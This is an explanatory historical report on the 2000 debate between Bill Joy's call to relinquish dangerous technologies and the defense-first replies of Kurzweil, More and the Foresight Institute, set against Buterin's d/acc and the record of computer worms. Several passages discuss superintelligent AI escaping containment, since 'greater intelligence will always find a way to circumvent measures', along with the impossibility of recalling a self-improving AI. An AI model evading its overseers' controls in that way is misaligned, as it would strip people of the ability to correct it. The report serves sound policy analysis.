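# Defense Instead of Restraint: The Futurists of 2000 and Defensive Accelerationism Since 2023

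## The dispute of 2000: give up dangerous technology or defend against it

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a view about how to live with technologies that could do catastrophic harm. Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that Fortune (2023) reported was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin summarized the view as building technologies that shift the balance from attack toward defense, without giving central authorities more power. He also treats superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a distinct danger, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he argued against letting a few well-meaning AI companies race ahead of everyone else.

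In April 2000 Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that people should give up some lines of research. Several futurists replied that society should keep developing technology, build defenses against its misuse, and ban only the worst designs. Their view, which this report calls the defense-first position, looks much like half of Buterin's. But Buterin's 2023 essay names neither Joy nor Ray Kurzweil, Joy's best-known opponent, so the resemblance alone does not prove that his view came from theirs.

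Comparing the two positions raises three questions: what d/acc inherited and by what route, how the treatment of AI changed in between, and whether the failures of the older position hold lessons for the newer one. Answering them requires knowing what Joy argued, because the defense-first position developed largely in response to him.

### What Joy argued

Joy was an odd person to call for restraint. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, codesigned three microprocessor architectures and worked on the ideas that became the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he denied being a Luddite and credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. Markoff (2000), in a news report on the essay, described him as an "unlikely prophet" breaking with a habitually optimistic industry.

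Joy began to worry in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage in it described two possible outcomes if machines came to do everything better than people. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. The passage turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

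So AI was in the argument from the start, but Joy built his case on self-replication. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many", he wrote. A self-replicating technology is one that can copy itself. A computer virus is the everyday example, because one infected machine infects others, and those infect more, without anyone launching the attack again. If every copy makes one new copy an hour and nothing stops the process, a single copy becomes 2ⁿ copies after *n* hours, which is about a thousand after ten hours and more than a billion after thirty.

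Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew runaway replication there as a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. He feared the same process in the physical world. Genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics seemed to be bringing it closer.

Joy thought the new technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, because they would need neither rare materials nor big facilities. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building a nuclear weapon, by contrast, had taken raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical weapons programs had also tended to need large-scale activity. He added that military laboratories had developed most of the older weapons, while companies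 were developing the newer technologies for profit. In his account, the companies were making a series of small advances that each looked sensible, so there was no obvious moment at which anyone decided to build something terrible.

Joy attached a particular disaster to each field:

- **Genetics.** The fear was an engineered plague like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively.
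- **Nanotechnology.** The fear was "gray goo", which the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, described as self-replicating nanorobots converting the natural environment into copies of themselves. Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.
- **Robotics.** The fear was an intelligent robot able to make improved copies of itself, and so a new species. Joy took from the roboticist Hans Moravec the claim that biological species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors.

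These cases differ in strength and in how much they depend on self-replication. Pathogens already copy themselves, so the genetic case requires only someone able to design a more dangerous one, while the nanotechnology case required a machine that did not exist. After talking to physicists, Joy had concluded that nanotechnology might not work soon, or ever. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist friend told him that molecular electronics, circuits whose parts are single molecules, had become practical. He then said that the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. That was a large leap, because a circuit made of molecules does not copy itself.

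In the case of robotics, the danger comes mostly from intelligence. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to make an intelligent robot possible. A machine that outcompetes people at everything would be dangerous even if it could not reproduce, and neither of Kaczynski's scenarios requires machines to copy themselves. Joy nevertheless classed AI as part of robotics and treated it as another self-replicating technology.

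### Why Joy rejected defenses

Before proposing his own remedy, Joy considered two others. One was to leave Earth and spread through the galaxy. He asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and doubted that those who left would escape humanity's problems. The other was to build a shield against each dangerous technology.

How well a shield works depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how cheap and easy it is to attack compared with defending. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains favor the defender and have helped it survive with very little central power. Technology can also shift the balance. Joy thought nanotechnology shifted it steeply toward attack, because destructive uses were far easier to create than constructive ones.

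Joy's first piece of evidence was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of the project. Clarke thought that local defenses might, at vast expense, let through only a few percent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole nation was nonsense. He also suspected that the technology for a total defense, perhaps a century away, would produce even more terrible weapons as a by-product. Leaks are a worse problem with a replicator than with a missile, because a single copy that gets through can start replicating again.

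Joy then turned to a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced Joy to nanotechnology in the 1980s. Drexler wanted an active nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, to stop dangerous replicators whether they escaped from a laboratory or were released on purpose. Later writers on both sides had this idea in mind when they compared technical defenses to an immune system that detects a self-replicating threat and neutralizes it as it spreads. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere.

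He reached the same verdict on robotics and genetic engineering, which he called "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest". Even if people could build the shields, he argued, developing them would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

Joy raised two objections to defense. The first is that the shield is itself a weapon. This is a serious problem for Drexler's design, which would release powerful autonomous machines into the biosphere, but it is hard to see how it applies to an air filter or a software patch, and Joy did not discuss such modest defenses. The second is that the attack will be ready before the defense. This objection could apply to any defense and is harder to answer, but Joy asserted it without estimating how long a defense would take in any of the three fields.

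### What he proposed instead

Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up research or development in a field because its results would be too dangerous. This applied to knowledge as well as products. Uranium has to be mined and refined, but anyone can copy an idea, and nobody can take it back once it is public.

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue nations or terrorists could then easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

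Joy also described a less encouraging precedent, the Baruch Plan. The United States put the plan before the United Nations in 1946, building on an earlier proposal that nations hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy thought a similar arms race over the new technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because such races are very hard to end once they begin.

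Joy also acknowledged that enforcement would require a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open proprietary work to inspection, and individuals would lose some privacy. Scientists and engineers would need a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues despite serious personal consequences. Joy accepted that verification becomes harder the more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that the military and commercial uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are hard to separate.

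This last concession seriously weakens Joy's case for relinquishment. The technologies are frightening because a small group with the right knowledge could use them to cause a catastrophe, but for the same reason a ban would have to reach every such group, which makes it hard to enforce. Joy's best example, a government closing down its own weapons program, does not show how to do this. His argument establishes the danger better than it shows which remedy to choose.

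It is also unclear how much Bill Joy wanted people to give up. He wrote of limiting the technologies that are "too dangerous" and the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge", but didn't say which research in a field such as genetics should stop. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, given proper care. His critics generally, and understandably, took him to mean whole fields, which made their own narrower bans look further from his position than they may have been.

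### The people on the other side

Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000), which called the new technologies inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which still allows for a very large risk. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy also cites, put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 percent.

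The philosopher Max More helped found the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Metanexus' short biography, *Max More*, also credits him with cofounding the Extropy Institute, an organization central to the movement. Within weeks of Joy's essay, More replied in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which rejected relinquishment as both unworkable and unethical. He then made the same case to the press in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000).

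Drexler belongs to the dispute mainly through his earlier work. He founded the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology and later turned to research on the risks of AI, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, had proposed a "broadcast architecture" to control nanomachines, and later wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* with Freitas. The book traces fears of runaway machine life back to writers of the 1910s and identifies *Engines of Creation* as the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. The defenses that Joy found naive therefore predated his essay, and their designers took the danger seriously.

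John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid criticized Joy without calling for defenses. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed with him that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but argued that technological prophets suffer from tunnel vision. In their view, these prophets overstate threats and underestimate solutions because they ignore the society around a technology, which moderates how it develops. This criticism applies to Kurzweil about as much as to Joy, since both men based their predictions largely on how fast machines were improving.

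## What the defense-first side proposed from 2000 to 2005

Kurzweil agreed with most of what Joy said about the danger. In *Promise and Peril*, he wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against commentators who doubted that the technologies Joy feared were feasible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanotechnology was at least one decade away and probably more than two. He disagreed with Joy about the remedy, specifically about what he called the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology people should give up at once.

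### Why Kurzweil rejected broad bans

Kurzweil first argued that nobody can separate the benefits of a technology from its dangers. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and more effective AIDS treatments, but it would also let someone design a pathogen. He quoted an unnamed observer who held that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Kurzweil then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, repeating the surprise that had unsettled Joy two years earlier. He agreed with Kaczynski that the good and bad parts are inseparable, but thought the good outweighs the harm.

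A broad ban on nanotechnology is hard even to define because the field is entangled with the rest of technology. Kurzweil saw nanotechnology as the result of a long trend toward smaller parts in every kind of technology, pursued by a great many projects for different reasons, so a government had no central program to close. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that giving up nanotechnology would essentially mean giving up all technology, which only a totalitarian system could enforce. He also expected competition to hurt anyone who tried, and called relinquishing technological advancement "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations.

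Kurzweil argued that a broad government ban would drive the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that the responsible researchers whom society relies on to build defenses would lose easy access to the tools they needed. The Foresight Institute argued similarly in its nanotechnology guidelines that a 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99 percent effective ban would hand the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

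Most of the case against Joy depends on this step, in which Kurzweil assumed that hidden work would carry on much as before. But a clandestine group can't recruit openly, raise money from investors or build on a steady flow of published results. A ban that left only a few such groups might delay a dangerous technology by years, even if it couldn't prevent it. Kurzweil's better point is that a broad ban would also stop the people building defenses. That would do serious harm where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, as they do with pathogens, but much less where the defense comes from another field, as an air filter does.

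The underground argument also applies to Kurzweil's narrower bans, because someone willing to break a ban on nanotechnology will also break a ban on one type of nanomachine. In his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute, More admitted that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment. Narrow bans can therefore keep careful people from causing accidents, but other measures are needed against malicious people.

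Kurzweil wanted scientists to adopt professional ethics that included fine-grained relinquishment, and regulators to oversee their work. He also wanted "immune" responses specific to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using automated word spotting to monitor a large flow of telephone calls. He acknowledged that surveillance conflicted with privacy, which had made the FBI's Carnivore email-monitoring system so contentious, but offered no rule for resolving the conflict. This reliance on state surveillance is one of the clearest differences between his proposal and d/acc, since Buterin wants defenses that don't give central authorities more power.

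Kurzweil (2001) gave much the same list in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Dertouzos accepted every item but called them partial remedies, because people had repeatedly failed to predict where technologies were heading. Those failures are a problem for anyone who wants a defense ready before the threat arrives. Kurzweil partly agreed by 2005, when he wrote that it was too early to develop specific defenses against nanotechnology because people had only a general idea of what they would be defending against.

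### Narrow bans and the Broadcast Architecture

Kurzweil took his first example of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines. Drexler, Merkle and others began drafting them at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute announced the first public version the next month in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

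The central rule reads: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The Foresight Institute recommended several ways to design machines that obey it. Engineers could make a machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. They could give it a termination date. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole plan, leaving a mutated machine useless and unable to evolve.

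All this was voluntary. The drafters were encouraged that privately funded researchers had followed the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA without being required to. The drafters hoped to put anyone who refused to comply at a competitive disadvantage, and as a group they declined to endorse any treaty.

Kurzweil's other example was a ban on self-replicating machines that contain their own codes for self-replication. Machines built on Merkle's Broadcast Architecture don't contain these codes. In earlier designs, including Drexler's assembler of 1986, each machine carried a complete set of plans for itself, so every copy it made had everything it needed to make another.

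Merkle proposed storing the building plans outside the machines that do the building. As he and Freitas explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a central computer stores the plans and broadcasts instructions to a large number of tiny constructors. The constructors are "gutless wonders" that can barely receive and follow an instruction such as moving an arm one nanometer to the left. In Merkle's early design, the instructions arrive as sound. The constructors can build more constructors only when the computer broadcasts instructions to do so, so switching off the broadcast stops the replication.

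Freitas and Merkle call this arrangement "inherently safe" because no constructor can function autonomously. A constructor without a memory and a decoder is also smaller and simpler, and the operator can quickly redirect it to build something new. Even an engineer who cared only about cost might therefore choose the safe design, which is an advantage when the rule is voluntary.

Kurzweil described a slightly different version in which replicators fetch their codes from a centralized secure server. A constructor that receives its instructions one movement at a time never stores the full plan, but a machine that downloads its codes stores them at least briefly. By 2005 Kurzweil had recognized that someone could modify the machine to keep the codes and pass them on to its copies. Designers could give it too little memory for the full code, but an attacker could add more. They could also encrypt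 the codes and make them expire, but people had easily defeated similar protections on music files. He concluded that each layer of protection would work only up to a certain level of sophistication.

Both versions have two further weaknesses. Anyone who seized the central computer could command every machine that received its signals, and a weapon builder would have no reason to use the architecture. The architecture is still a good safeguard against accidents in the laboratories that adopt it.

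Kurzweil also acknowledged that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in natural biology. Living things carry their full plans with them. Freitas and Merkle point out that a cell does use a kind of broadcasting internally. Its nucleus sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, follow the instructions in them. But the cell also copies its DNA whenever it divides, so the transmitter multiplies along with the receivers and nobody outside can turn it off. A virus likewise brings its own genes into the cell it infects.

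Kurzweil hoped that nanotechnology would one day replace DNA as the source of a cell's codes, so that doctors could shut off unwanted replication such as cancer. Wild and engineered pathogens would still carry ordinary genes. The defense-first side's most fully developed safeguard therefore applied to machines that didn't exist, not to the pathogens that Kurzweil told Congress were the most immediate danger.

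### A technological immune system

Bans and safe designs would not stop someone who deliberately released a replicator, so Kurzweil also wanted a technological immune system. His 2005 book shows how demanding the job would be. He estimated that a nanorobot would need about 10³⁹ copies of itself to replace all the living matter on Earth, which takes about 130 doublings. Freitas had estimated that each doubling would take at least about 100 seconds, so the replacement could in principle take about three and a half hours.

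In practice the robots would have to travel, and Kurzweil thought they would need weeks to spread around the globe, which would give people time to notice them. But an attacker could first distribute the robots thinly around the world, using only about one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵, and then have them all multiply where they were. Fifty doublings would be enough, and Kurzweil estimated that these would take about ninety minutes. A defense would have to be in place beforehand and detect the robots while they were still extremely rare.

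Freitas and Kurzweil disagreed about how to build the shield. Freitas thought that a surveillance system with factories already in place around the world could make enough defending robots without either the factories or the robots copying themselves. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but that the defenders would eventually have to replicate too, because a fixed number of them would lose to attackers that kept doubling. He therefore asked for an exception to the Foresight Institute's rule against self-replicating machines in the natural environment.

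This brings back Joy's objection that a shield might attack what it is supposed to protect. Kurzweil answered that human immune systems sometimes cause autoimmune disease, yet nobody would choose to live without one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because when one person's immune system fails, everyone else's still works, but a single planetary system could fail everywhere at once. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Charles Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker made the defenders replicate endlessly. The character "Ray" replies, "We'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" Joy could reasonably have taken that as a concession.

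Kurzweil's plans for biology were much more practical. He wanted to speed up work on general-purpose antiviral treatments, such as those based on RNA interference, which blocks the activity of particular genes. He also proposed testing random blood samples around the world for unknown pathogens and strengthening the World Health Organization. He had advised Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on such defenses. These measures don't require releasing a dangerous machine, so Joy's complaint about shields barely applies to them.

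Although Kurzweil attacked relinquishment, he did not oppose every pause. He praised the ten-month moratorium on gene splicing in the 1970s, which ended when scientists agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference, and thought that well-defined temporary moratoriums might sometimes be needed again.

### The argument from computer viruses

Immune systems for nanotechnology were imaginary, so Kurzweil needed evidence that people could contain any self-replicating technology at all. He offered the computer virus as a "test case", though he claimed only "a small measure of comfort" from it. His argument in *Promise and Peril* goes like this:

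1. The computer virus is a self-replicating technology that didn't exist a few decades earlier.
2. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones could destroy the computer networks they spread through.
3. Instead, an "immune system" developed in response and has been largely effective. The damage is "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and communication links.
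4. Computer viruses are usually not deadly, but this strengthens the case. It encourages more people to release them, and it makes everyone else more relaxed about responding.
5. If a replicator could kill on a large scale, people would respond far more intensely.

The implied conclusion is that society has a good chance of containing deadlier replicators as well. Kurzweil repeated the argument to Congress in 2003 and cited the response to terrorism since September 11, 2001, as support for the fifth step. He added that the software industry had succeeded without regulation or professional certification. By then he had dropped the percentage and wrote only "a small fraction". He had also become less willing to call computer viruses harmless, because hospitals used software to monitor critical care patients and airlines used it to fly planes.

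The percentage was little more than an assertion, because Kurzweil estimated neither the damage nor the benefit. If computers brought benefits of $1 trillion a year, for example, his claim would mean that viruses did less than $1 billion of damage. Even a correct comparison of total damage with total benefit would only help someone decide whether computers are worth having. They could learn little from it about the worst attack that could happen, and no amount of benefit makes up for an attack that kills everyone.

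The reply about deadlier threats has a similar problem. Expected harm is roughly

*H = N × p × D*

where *N* is the number of attacks, *p* is the chance that an attack gets past the defenses, and *D* is the damage done by one that does. Kurzweil argued that *N* and *p* would both be lower for a lethal replicator. They may well be, but *D* would be far higher. Suppose lethality cuts the number of attacks by a factor of 1,000 and the chance of success by a factor of 10, but multiplies the damage by a million. Expected harm is then 100 times as large as before. These numbers are only illustrative, but Kurzweil gave none that pointed the other way.

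There is also a limit to how far *N* can fall. Kurzweil argued in 2005 that the vast majority of virus writers would stop if they thought their programs would kill people. This is plausible for pranksters but doesn't apply to someone who wants mass death. Kurzweil himself warned in the same book that ordinary deterrence fails against enemies who don't value their own survival.

As for *p*, Kurzweil was relying on the defenders' effort, but they might be short of time instead. A speaker at a Stanford symposium in April 2000, evidently Moravec, made the same inference. According to the transcript *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he expected an engineered disease to do perhaps considerable damage before the world mobilized a thousand times as many people to fight it as had created it. If the defenders' work grows with the number of copies, ten doublings are enough to cancel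 that thousandfold advantage.

Software is also unusually easy to defend. An antivirus company can send an update through the same network that carries the virus, and the owner of an infected computer can erase it and restore a backup. A vaccine has to work safely in human bodies, and then it has to be manufactured and given to millions of people. Kurzweil saw part of this difference but blamed it mainly on regulation. He told Congress that a bioterrorist doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while the scientists building defenses do. Faster approval would help, but researchers would still have to test whether the vaccine worked. In 2005 Kurzweil conceded that, because medical innovation moved so slowly, people "cannot have the same confidence" about the abuse of biotechnology.

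The most serious difficulty is that Kurzweil expected defenses against nanotechnology to develop the way software defenses had. Programmers responded to each new virus in turn and gradually learned to detect new ones early, without anyone designing the defenses as a whole. An immune system that learns this way has to survive the early attacks, and Kurzweil himself wrote that trial and error cannot deal with existential risks, meaning risks to the survival of humanity.

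The argument is right that self-replication alone doesn't guarantee disaster, and that a defense can keep up with a replicator when people detect it and distribute the remedy quickly, and can repair the damage. That is a fair answer to the claim that defense always loses, but it doesn't show that pathogens or nanorobots would meet those conditions.

### More's reply and the question for Merkle

More's reply to Joy came five months before Kurzweil's and was angrier. He called relinquishment "ethically appalling" as well as unworkable. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He saw no chance that six billion people would agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. Enforcing an agreement by coercion, he argued, would turn a "utopian fantasy" into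 a "frightening dystopia".

More then compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. He granted that relinquishment would be rational if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he denied both conditions. He put the chance of achieving global relinquishment at practically zero, and thought that partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely by "disarming the responsible". He considered the sacrifice enormous, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure.

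More also disagreed with Joy about values. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he valued mere survival less than the search for knowledge and human progress. Few people outside the transhumanist movement would accept that view, but his practical case doesn't depend on it.

More wanted open societies to develop the dangerous technologies faster than anyone else and to concentrate on protections against them. These are separate policies, but More treated them as one program. Faster development gives defenders better knowledge, but it also produces discoveries that attackers can copy, and it can provoke rivals to speed up. More did not explain how to get the protections without starting a race. Whether his plan would make people safer depends on the offense-defense balance in each field.

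Joy had put almost exactly this question to Merkle at the Stanford symposium, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized. An attendee described the exchange in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), written four days later. As the attendee paraphrased him, Merkle said that it was a tough world and that people had to get to the technology before someone with a different outlook did. Joy asked, "Is nanotechnology mainly offensive or defensive?", and the attendee wrote that Merkle "fudged" his reply.

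The attendee plainly preferred Joy, so "fudged" should be read with some caution. Perhaps there was no honest short answer. Merkle had helped write guidelines that treat nanotechnology as a range of technologies with very different risks, so "it depends" would have been a sensible answer. But developing nanotechnology first is good advice only if doing so lets people protect themselves. If nanotechnology mainly favors attack, the leader gains a better weapon but still has no defense when the next group catches up.

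Kurzweil also left open whether defenses would be ready in time. He wrote in 2005 that defensive technologies should stay one or more steps ahead of destructive ones, "or at least no more than a quick step behind". Against a replicator that doubles every hundred seconds, a defense that is a quick step behind could come too late. His belief in accelerating progress doesn't resolve this, because progress can accelerate for destructive technologies as well as defensive ones.

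### What the position offered against AI

Kurzweil named three perils in *Promise and Peril*: engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanotechnology, and robots more intelligent than people. He asked who could say that the robots would "remain reliably friendly to mere humans", but didn't pursue the question. The Foresight Institute's rule, the Broadcast Architecture and the computer virus argument all concern things that copy themselves. Professional ethics, regulation and surveillance could in principle apply to AI, but Kurzweil didn't explain how, and his examples of surveillance were ways of catching people.

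More had gone a little further in May 2000, when he considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and called for more thought about how to limit "runaway independent superintelligent AI". He suspected that this subject got less attention than nanotechnology because AI seemed to get further away as research advanced. He proposed that people absorb the machines by connecting computers to their bodies and organizations, just as companies such as Cisco and Microsoft had prospered by embracing and extending new technologies. People would then avoid a contest with the machines, he argued, because "they become part of us".

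In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote much more than before about what he called strong AI, meaning AI at human level and beyond. He expected it to far surpass human abilities soon after matching them. The Broadcast Architecture works because nanomachines are unintelligent, and he thought an intelligent machine would easily get around such barriers. He thought no purely technical strategy could work, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence has devised.

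That claim is too strong. Greater intelligence doesn't let anyone do the impossible, and whether a machine can escape a restriction depends on what it can reach as well as how intelligent it is. Kurzweil also passed quickly over the possibility of building a machine that wouldn't try to escape. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on this under the name "friendly AI". He argued that people would have to get the design right the first time, since nobody could recall an AI that was improving itself. Kurzweil found such proposals useful for discussion, but thought no strategy then available could guarantee that a future AI would share human ethics.

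His alternative was to make AI more likely to reflect values such as liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge. He thought people could do this by promoting those values in their own society, and by letting AI develop in small steps in an open market, where buyers had to accept each step. He expected secret government programs to make matters worse. Above all, he expected machine intelligence to become part of human bodies and brains, so that it would reflect human values "because it will be us". He admitted the strategy was vague and "certainly not foolproof".

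The market part of this plan is weak. Buyers choose products that are useful to them, which does little to protect other people the products might harm. Development in small steps is reassuring only if people can notice and undo mistakes, and Kurzweil had just accepted that they could not recall a self-improving AI.

The hope of merging with machines, which Buterin later took up in his own way, depends on people doing so before anyone builds a powerful standalone AI. The standalone AI might easily come first, because it doesn't require surgery or medical trials and isn't limited by the speed of a human brain. Even a successful merger would carry over the values of whoever merged, including people who wanted to do harm. Kurzweil's argument that AI "will be us" therefore doesn't account for terrorists, the danger he took most seriously elsewhere.

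In the book, AI was also a defensive tool. Software that spots suspicious words in telephone calls is such a tool, because people choose its task and can switch it off. Kurzweil wanted strong AI to do something much harder. He predicted that antiviral technologies based on nanorobots would end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and that strong AI would in turn end the threat from malicious nanorobots. Each defense would use a more powerful technology, which would bring a greater danger of its own. Strong AI came last, and Kurzweil had no further technology to defend against it.

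He seems to have known this. Later in the imaginary conversation in which Darwin asks about hackers, "Ray" says the good news is that strong AI will be smart enough to help keep defenses ahead of destructive nanotechnology. When Ned Ludd, the legendary machine breaker, adds, "Assuming it's on our side," Ray answers, "Indeed."

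## How its forecasts and defenses fared from 2001 to 2022

Malicious software was the one self-replicating technology already spreading in 2000, so its record is the most direct test of the defense-first position. In October of that year, Kurzweil called the "immune system" against computer viruses largely effective and put their damage at much less than a thousandth of the benefit of computing. Five months earlier, the ILOVEYOU virus had spread around the world by email. *Information Security* (2001), testimony by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Computer Economics that the virus cost more than $8 billion. For Kurzweil's figure to hold that year, computing would have had to bring more than $8 trillion in benefits, about a quarter of the output of the world economy. That is not absurd, but it accounts for the damage from only one virus.

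### Worms and ransomware

On July 19, 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 250,000 systems in nine hours. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone having to open an email. Computer Economics estimated the losses at over $2.4 billion. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Code Red exploited about a month before, and owners could remove the worm by installing the patch and restarting. This fits Kurzweil's picture of a quick, cheap cure. But GAO warned that Code Red II, which used the same flaw, left a back door for other attackers, so owners had to wipe the disk and reinstall everything.

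The Slammer worm, which appeared on January 25, 2003, spread too fast for a cure to stop it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, partly from the traffic it sent to an unused network. Within 10 minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Airlines canceled flights, cash machines failed, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals.

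At first Slammer followed the standard model for a worm that picks its targets at random:

*da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and *K* is the number of machines each infected one compromises per unit of time at the start. While *a* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/*K* units of time. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, and Slammer was roughly a hundred times faster. Patching machines beforehand lowers *K*, because fewer of the worm's random probes find a vulnerable machine, and limits how many machines the worm can infect. Blocking the worm's traffic once *a* is close to 1 protects almost no machines.

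Network operators blocked Slammer, many of them within an hour. This eased the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread. They concluded that people could not respond to such worms in time and that defenses had to be automatic. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier that would have worked, but many computer owners had not installed it. The damage could easily have been much worse, because Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything.

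The delay in installing the patch is an example of deployment lag, the time between when a defense is invented and when it protects most of the people who need it. Kurzweil focused on how well programmers responded to new viruses and paid much less attention to how long everyone else took to use the programmers' defenses.

The same problem returned on May 12, 2017, when a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. The health service canceled an estimated 19,000 or more appointments, and emergency departments in five areas had to send patients elsewhere. The service's digital agency had issued critical alerts about patching in March and April, but the health department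 had no formal way to check whether anyone had followed them.

WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address, which kept the worm from locking more machines. The National Audit Office found that the disruption could have been worse without that luck.

NotPetya followed in June. The White House blamed the Russian military and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Russia had aimed it at Ukraine, but it reached about 200,000 computers worldwide, and the shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million recovering, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). Like WannaCry, it exploited a Windows flaw that became public when someone leaked US National Security Agency hacking tools. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to enter patched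 ones, so faster patching would have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

The US government attributed both attacks of 2017 to states, and WannaCry locked computers in hospitals. Kurzweil's hope that most virus writers would be unwilling to kill people was little help against such attacks.

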